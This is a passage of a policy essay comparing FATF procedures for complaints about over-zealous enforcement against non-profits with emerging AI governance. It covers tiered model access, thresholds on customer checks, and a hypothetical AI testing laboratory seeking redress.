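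Some developers now offer vetted users a less restricted model. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to the public, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This is much better than refusing everyone, and it resembles Singapore's approach of adjusting the account to the customer. But the scheme is for organisations, and a freelance tester may have none to apply through. A good laboratory may also fail the vetting because it is in a country that American companies regard as risky. The developer gains little from approving either of them, and would take the blame if one turned out to be a criminal.

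### Making the small customer safe to serve

An AI standard can change that calculation before firms get used to refusing people. The most useful rule would be a threshold below which a firm has no duty to check identities and faces no penalty for not checking. For cloud computing, the threshold might be 10²⁴ operations a year, about what thirty of those 2023 chips can perform running continuously. A developer could try to stay under it by splitting work between accounts, as launderers split deposits. But reaching 10²⁶ would take a hundred accounts, and a provider can look for linked accounts without checking the identity of every small customer.

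Beyond the minimum requirements, the standard should protect a firm that has made and recorded a reasonable check. It should also require simpler checks for low-risk customers, which the FATF for a long time only allowed. A provider would then break the standard by demanding a full ownership history from a public university, but not by accepting the university's word. Supervisors would have to follow these rules in practice. They could publish cases in which a firm's customer later did harm but the firm was not penalized because its check had been sound. Compliance departments would probably learn more from three such cases than from a page of guidance on proportionality.

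The EU code of practice already has a rule of this kind for testers. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, to publish the criteria for choosing those evaluators, and not to retaliate against those who test in good faith. Testers who are refused access can at least check the decision against the published criteria.

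This should not apply equally to every model ability. If a model could walk someone through making a pandemic virus, one wrong approval might do more harm than thousands of wrong refusals, so a developer should refuse by default and require biologists to apply for access. Few requests are that dangerous. Most questions about how a virus spreads or how a piece of malware works have answers in textbooks, and refusing to answer them by default would mainly hurt students.

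Vetting also costs a lot when every firm repeats it. Smets describes Project Mandala, an experiment in which the banks in a payment chain would check compliance once and pass on a proof that the others can verify. Developers could do the same for researchers, with one body vetting a laboratory and every company accepting the result. A small laboratory would fill in one form instead of six. But one mistaken refusal would shut it out everywhere, whereas a charity refused by one bank can usually try another. The vetting body would also hold a list of people who know how to break into computer systems, which several governments would want to obtain.

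## Detecting harm and correcting it

For most of its history, the FATF had no routine way to learn that a government's rules were hurting charities. The FATF team that studied side effects in 2021 conceded that the organization often learned of such cases from stakeholder complaints or from another international body that happened to be reviewing the same law.

### From the rule to a complaints procedure

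| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2001 | FATF members adopt the rule on charities |
| 2013 | NPOs start a joint campaign to change it |
| June 2014 | The FATF publishes its first study of how terrorists abuse NPOs |
| November 2015 | The FATF consults the public on the rule's interpretive note |
| June 2016 | Members rewrite Recommendation 8 for the first time |
| February 2021 | The Plenary orders a stocktake of the standards' side effects |
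| October 2023 | Members rewrite Recommendation 8 again |
| February 2024 | Members change the assessment method to match |
| June 2025 | Members agree a procedure for reports that a country's rules harm NPOs |

Most of the pressure came from the Global NPO Coalition on FATF, a loose network of non-profits. It started late because charities had needed almost a decade to trace their trouble to the FATF, a small body in Paris. The earliest public consultation on Recommendation 8 listed in FATF's *Non-profit organisations* took place in November 2015, fourteen years after the FATF adopted the rule. The following April, NPO representatives met FATF members and observers at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. By 2021 the coalition was meeting FATF officials after a plenary to hear what members had decided. At one such meeting, according to Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Update on FATF Unintended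 Consequences Workstream* (2021), the project team asked for ideas on remedies by 25 July, in time for a wider review of how the FATF evaluates countries. The FATF's vice-president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo of Mexico, took part, and she was president when members adopted the complaints procedure four years later.

FATF's *Mitigating Unintended Consequences* says the FATF "took the initiative" in starting the stocktake, while the Global NPO Coalition on FATF (2023) credits years of advocacy with forcing it to act. Both accounts could be true, since only FATF members can start a project and somebody had to persuade them.

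The team studied four themes: de-risking, the exclusion of poor people from banking, undue targeting of NPOs, and damage to human rights, chiefly the right to a fair process. It published a six-page synopsis of a longer report. The FATF had never systematically studied how its standards affected human rights, so the team had almost nothing to build on. It identified three ways misapplied standards could damage them: terrorist financing offences so vague that they catch innocent conduct, investigations that ignore the presumption of innocence, and asset freezes that people cannot challenge or that leave them without money for basic expenses. It also found that most countries still did not adequately assess the risks in their NPO sector, twenty years after the FATF had told them to regulate it.

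A second phase was meant to produce remedies. The FATF adopted a new text of Recommendation 8 and a new assessment method, and changed Recommendation 1, before its members agreed on a complaints procedure at a joint meeting with the European regional body in June 2025. FATF (2025) announced the procedure in one sentence. The US Treasury gave more detail, welcoming the FATF's new ability to deal with countries that disrupt non-profit and humanitarian work "under the guise" of fighting money laundering.

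The work took four years and four months from the start of the stocktake. RUSI's 2021 commentary *Good Intentions*, by Tom Keatinge, Stephen Reimer and Isabella Chase, complained that the FATF could move quickly on new risks, such as cryptocurrency, but that its progress on side effects was "glacial, at best". The comparison is fair, since FATF members brought cryptocurrency businesses into the standards in October 2018 and finished the detailed rules by June 2019.

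### How a report moves through the FATF

The West African regional body, GIABA (2026), reprints the procedure in full in its own rulebook, apparently copying the FATF's text so closely that it kept cross-references to the original's paragraph numbers. The FATF amended its procedures again in June 2026, so some details may have changed.

1. Two parties report to the FATF that a country is applying its NPO rules in a way that unduly disrupts or discourages legitimate work. A party can be a member country of the FATF or of a regional body, the IMF or the World Bank.
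2. The co-chairs of the Evaluations and Compliance Group, the FATF committee that handles evaluations, make a first review. They check that the complaint falls within the FATF standards on NPOs and clearly shows how the country's measures do the damage.
3. The secretariat collects information for them from the country, the two parties and NPOs. It adds past evaluations, credible publications, comparisons with earlier complaints and suggested remedies.
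4. If the co-chairs find too little evidence, they explain why in a short note to the committee and the matter ends. Otherwise the secretariat sends every FATF delegation a paper that names the two parties. The committee takes it up at its next meeting if the reports arrived at least six weeks before.
5. If the committee accepts the complaint, it recommends action to the Plenary, which decides.

The Plenary's mildest option is to ask the country to report on what it is doing about the problem. It can also ask the country to apply for a new rating on Recommendation 8, issue a public statement, or refer the country to its regional body. The harshest option is to apply the "enhanced measures" that members normally face for ignoring a bad evaluation. Under the FATF's procedures for the fifth round of evaluations, these start with a mission to meet the country's ministers. The FATF can then formally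 state that the country is insufficiently in compliance, and after that discuss suspending its membership.

The new rating may be the most useful of these. Many countries got their current rating before 2024, from assessors who hardly considered whether the rules were excessive. A country that applies again has to meet the new test.

The IMF and the World Bank can't be the two parties that start the process. If the accused country is a FATF member, at least one of the two must be another member. If it belongs only to a regional body, one of them must be a member of that body or of the FATF. So at least one government must be willing to accuse another by name in a paper that all the delegations read.

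The FATF has published no reason for requiring two parties. It probably modelled the rule on an older procedure for challenging the quality of an evaluation report before publication, which also requires two parties with the same concern and a first review by the same co-chairs. Requiring a second party makes it harder for a government to use the process against a neighbour it dislikes, and it limits the work for a small secretariat. But the older procedure defines "party" more broadly, to include all the FATF's observers and the secretariat. A UN office can therefore help challenge a rating that looks inconsistent under the older procedure, but can't use this one to help report that a country is closing charities.

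Requiring a second signature can also stop a good complaint. Suppose ten governments know about a case, and each independently has a 10% chance of being willing to report it. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, but the chance that at least two are is only about 26%. Real governments don't decide independently. One may join once another has gone first, which would raise the 26%. If the accused country is a major trading partner of all ten, both figures will be much closer to zero.

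The FATF meets about every four months, and complaints are due six weeks before a meeting, so one that arrives a day late waits more than five months for its first discussion. ECNL's *FATF Unintended Consequences (UIC) Process* (2025), a guide for charities, sets out a twelve-week timetable ending on the day of the committee's meeting. It gives a charity two weeks to find two parties willing to report and another four to get their reports to the secretariat. Two weeks seems very short for persuading a foreign ministry to agree.

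### Countries under evaluation and on the grey list

If the country is undergoing an evaluation or about to have one, the complaint goes to its assessors, who consider it as part of the evaluation. That avoids two inquiries into the same law. A complaint about the United States in 2026 would therefore have gone to the team whose report the Plenary still has to adopt by consensus.

For a country on the grey list, the review group that prepares the lists takes over and has more leverage. It can propose changing the public statement about the country or adding an item on NPOs to the country's action plan, which the country must address before it can leave the list. The coalition had asked for this because, in its experience, much of the documented suppression of NPOs happens while governments are trying to satisfy reviewers or get off the list.

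Burkina Faso would have been an obvious first case. In July 2025, a month after FATF members agreed the procedure, its military government adopted the law that lets the cabinet dissolve associations. The country was still on the grey list and wanted to leave it. Two governments had until about early September to file reports for the October meeting. There is no sign that any did, and the FATF took Burkina Faso off the list in October.

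Regional bodies can adopt the FATF's procedure or design their own. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's body for evaluating mostly European countries outside the FATF, opted in to the FATF's procedure at its 70th plenary. Under MONEYVAL's *Rules of procedure for the 6th round of mutual evaluations*, complaints about its members still go to the FATF. MONEYVAL's secretariat collects the laws in question, helps to translate them into English or French, and tells the FATF about any evaluation already under way. The FATF may then refer the country back to MONEYVAL and say how it expects the problem to be handled. This division of work is sensible, since officials in Strasbourg are more likely to know what a Balkan law on associations does in practice. But a country's neighbours may also treat it more leniently than the FATF Plenary would.

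By early December 2026, almost eighteen months after members agreed the procedure, there was no public record that anyone had used it. The FATF's account of its June 2026 plenary doesn't mention a case, and neither did its page on non-profits in late November. Someone may have filed a complaint without it becoming public, since a complaint that fails the first review ends in an internal note, which the published steps don't require the FATF to disclose. But if the Plenary had acted on a complaint, there would probably be some public sign of it, because the procedure could embarrass governments.

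### Who should be able to complain

In *Key Outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary Impacting Civil Society* (2025), the Global NPO Coalition on FATF welcomed the procedure but called its trigger too narrow because it leaves out most FATF observers and independent experts such as the UN Special Rapporteurs, who report to the UN Human Rights Council on particular rights. NPOs can't file complaints themselves. The coalition also regretted that the FATF had not consulted the public on the text. It described the plenary discussions as contentious, which suggests that some members wanted an even weaker procedure.

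Several Special Rapporteurs then wrote jointly to the FATF, warning that the procedure risked being ineffective and lacking legitimacy unless NPOs and independent human rights bodies could take part (Global NPO Coalition on FATF, *UN Special Rapporteurs call for civil society's role in FATF mechanism*). According to the Balkan Civil Society Development Network, they also said that governments often pass restrictive laws in the long gaps between evaluations. The procedure ought to cover those gaps, but it can do so only if some government is monitoring them and is willing to raise concerns.

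There are decent arguments for letting states filter complaints. Anyone can found an NPO, so a government could set up a friendly one to complain about a rival. A small secretariat could not investigate hundreds of complaints in dozens of languages. The Plenary works by consensus, so it would not act on a complaint that no member supports, even if the secretariat agreed with it. An NPO whose director has just been arrested may also be safer if a foreign ministry makes the accusation.

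The experience of other institutions weakens the argument that there would be too many complaints to handle. Since 1993 the World Bank has had an Inspection Panel, to which any two or more people can complain that a project the Bank finances has harmed them. The panel received fewer than 200 requests in its first thirty years. The Bank answers for its own projects, whereas the FATF would be judging how sovereign governments apply its standards. But it is evidently possible to sort weak complaints from strong ones, and Interpol's commission also does this with complaints from people whom governments want to arrest.

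Critics have said less about a separate weakness, the procedure's scope. A complaint must concern how a country applies its obligations on NPOs, whether under Recommendation 8 or any other FATF standard that touches them. But half the cases of misuse that RUSI collected involved journalists, politicians and others outside any NPO, which the procedure does not cover. It also excludes a charity whose bank has dropped it, unless a government rule caused the closure. And since the complaint must show how the country *is implementing* its obligations, a bill still before parliament is probably too early, although it was at that stage that campaigners in Zimbabwe stopped the first version of a restrictive law.

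In 2021 Keatinge and his colleagues at RUSI proposed much stronger measures than the FATF adopted. FATF members would fund an independent ombudsperson, who would investigate grievances, publish an annual report on abuses of the standards and have a guaranteed speaking slot at every plenary. Countries named in the report would have to respond in their regular follow-up reports. If the ombudsperson found that a country was abusing the standards, the FATF would put it on the grey list until it stopped.

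| | FATF procedure of 2025 | RUSI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a case | Two parties, at least one of them a government | The ombudsperson, on behalf of those affected |
| Who examines it | FATF committee co-chairs | The ombudsperson's office |
| What the public sees | A statement, if the Plenary agrees to one | An annual report on abuses |
| Heaviest penalty | Enhanced measures | The grey list |

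Their precedent was the ombudsperson who hears removal requests from people on the UN Security Council's list of al-Qaeda and Islamic State suspects. The FATF could copy a feature of that office which RUSI's commentary doesn't discuss. Since 2011, a name the ombudsperson recommends removing has come off the list after 60 days unless every member of the Council's committee agrees to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. A few members therefore can't block a removal within the committee. The FATF needs consensus to issue a public statement, so a country with a few friends there can be able to prevent one.

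The grey list is the weak part of RUSI's plan. Listing a country would frighten finance ministries, as the commentary argues, but it would also lead banks to check payments to that country more heavily, including payments to the charities whose treatment caused the listing. An ombudsperson who reported publicly but had no power to list countries would do less damage and might be nearly as useful. Members would also be more likely to approve this, though they would be funding an office to criticise them.

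### What works closer to home

A charity in Kenya or Nigeria will usually get further with its own regulator than with the FATF. Nigeria, Uganda and Kenya have working groups in which NPOs, regulators and banks meet. The best evidence that these groups help is Nigeria's joint assessment of the sector's risks, which spared most NPOs the heavier rules. The groups can also deal with small problems that would never reach an FATF plenary. For example, a bank's compliance officer can explain which document would have released a payment.

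Nobody has compared countries with and without these groups, so the evidence is limited to a few success stories. The groups also depend on the government's good faith, and the Civic Advisory Hub found repression in all three countries. A joint group can help an official who has misread the standard, but it is unlikely to stop a security service that wants to imprison a particular activist.

Many governments don't invite NPOs to take part. Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *From Reform to Implementation* (2026), an account of a workshop for 18 Latin American jurisdictions in Lima that July, describes Guatemala's new law against money laundering. The law correctly exempts NPOs from bank-style duties, but the national coordinating body consists of nine agencies and has no seat for the sector. The same account reports that Austria counted 1,200 NPOs that met the FATF definition and judged 80 of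 them at risk, while Colombia's search by type of economic activity produced 132,368 that might be relevant. Colombia has about six times as many people as Austria, and its list is 110 times as long. Colombian officials acknowledge that their classification is imperfect, and NPOs could help them shorten the list before the organizations on it are given new duties.

NPOs can also write to the assessors. Before Canada's evaluation, the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition of 44 Canadian organisations, wrote to warn them of disproportionate scrutiny, according to the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Mutual Evaluation*.

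MONEYVAL has a dedicated address for such evidence. According to its *Mitigating the unintended consequences of the FATF Standards*, the secretariat wants material at least two months before the visit and passes it to the assessed country with the source's name. It is fair to show a government the evidence against it, but this means an NPO that fears closure has to put its name to an accusation. There is also no mechanism for telling the NPO whether anyone used what it sent.

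### Who sits on the AI bodies

AI standards are at the stage the FATF was at in the 1990s. More outsiders are involved now, but there are not many more ways to complain.

| Body | Who decides | Who else takes part | Complaints it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government institutes | Civil society groups joined the Seoul meeting in July 2026 | No public channel |
| ISO and IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies, one vote each | Liaison organisations, without a vote | Appeals by national bodies against committee decisions |
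| European committee on AI standards | National standards bodies | Consumer, trade union, environmental and small-business groups, without a vote | Appeals about how the committee made a standard |
| EU AI Act | The Commission and national regulators | An advisory forum of companies, academics and civil society | From anyone, about breaches of the Act |
| G7 reporting framework | G7 governments and the OECD | Companies that report | No public channel |

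Having a seat on a standards committee matters less than having time to attend. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee on AI worked for companies or consultancies. Drafting takes years of meetings. A company can pay someone to attend them, but a university's AI testers mostly can't, and a hospital that fine-tunes models probably doesn't know the committee exists.

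None of these bodies has a procedure for complaints that a government has applied its standard too widely. The AI Act comes closest to a balanced system. It gives anyone the right to tell a national regulator that somebody is breaking the Act, but no matching right to complain that the regulator is demanding more than the Act requires. EU law partly fills that gap. The Act is meant to stop member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems, and anyone can complain to the Commission, free of charge, that a member state is breaking EU law, though the Commission can choose not to act. A university might not have grounds for such a complaint, because the Act exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, and a member state could argue that it is free to regulate whatever the Act leaves out.

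Under trade law, a single government can question another's technical rules in a World Trade Organization committee, including for going further than an international standard, whereas the FATF requires two parties. But the committee deals with obstacles to trade, so a laboratory that sells nothing would have difficulty interesting a trade ministry in its complaint.

### A laboratory's complaint

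A hypothetical case shows what would happen if an AI standard-setter simply adopted the FATF's procedure. A professor and four doctoral students test published AI models for dangerous abilities. On 1 March their government makes accreditation mandatory for such testing, and only organisations with ten permanent staff can obtain it. The rule's preamble says an international standard on safety evaluations requires this, but the standard covers only the developers of the largest models and states that countries need not accredit evaluators. The regulator orders the laboratory to stop testing.

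The laboratory can't file a complaint, so it needs two governments to file one for it. The natural candidates are governments whose AI institutes belong to the same network as the institute that advised on the rule. Their officials test models together, need one another's cooperation, and would have to sign the complaint, so most complaints would probably never be filed.

Suppose two governments agree, and the standard-setter meets in mid-February, mid-June and mid-October, roughly as the FATF does. The deadline for the June meeting is the start of May, which leaves nine weeks. If the two foreign ministries take ten weeks, the first discussion will be in October.

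At the first review, the government replies that the rule rests on its own national security law and that the preamble was merely badly worded. If the co-chairs accept this, the complaint falls outside the standard and the laboratory remains closed. The government has now admitted that the international standard did not require the closure, but the laboratory cannot use this admission under the FATF's steps, because the co-chairs' note goes only to the committee.

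If the complaint survives, the committee recommends that the government report back. The government reports in February, almost a year after the order, and announces a review. By then the doctoral students have changed subject and nobody uses the models they were testing. Stronger actions are mostly unavailable. AI oversight has no official ratings to lower and no list that a government would fear being put on, and a public statement would need the agreement of the government's partners.

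Most of this delay comes from combining two questions that different people should decide. One competent person can determine whether the standard requires the rule by reading the rule, the passage that cites the standard, and evidence that the laboratory is outside the standard's scope. How to respond to the government is a political question, and states will insist on deciding it.

The standard-setter could let anyone affected by a national rule ask an independent officer how the standard should be read, without needing a sponsor. The officer would ask the government for its view and publish an answer within 30 days. The answer would stand unless all members agreed to withdraw it, as with the UN ombudsperson's recommendations. Penalties could still require action by two governments and a plenary.

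In the invented case, the laboratory writes on 1 April and by 1 May has a public letter saying that the standard does not require accreditation. The letter doesn't lift the ban, but the laboratory can show it to a court, a newspaper or a member of parliament. The letter also gives a government that made an honest mistake an easy way to correct it. Two foreign governments that would never have started the case might also find it easier to support once there is a finding.

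Large developers would try to use such an office against rules they dislike. The office would answer most of them with a short letter confirming that the standard covers them, which takes little effort. A harder case is a laboratory that shouldn't be running its tests, perhaps because it wants to see whether a model can help it grow a dangerous virus. The officer would rule only on what the standard requires, and the government could still ban the work, giving its own reasons.

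It would be hard to keep complainants anonymous, since a government can easily guess who complained about a rule that closed one laboratory. The officer could accept complaints from a university association or a foreign colleague, so that the people at risk don't have to sign. The officer should also publish the number of complaints each year, including those that failed, with the country and outcome of each. The standard-setter would then at least know which of its sentences governments misread most often, something the FATF learned only from campaigners.

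A laboratory that loses its cloud account rather than its permission would need a different route for complaints, because no government has cited the standard against it. The nearest existing route is the network of national contact points under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. These contact points take complaints about companies from anyone with a legitimate interest, but they can usually only offer to mediate, and a company may decline.
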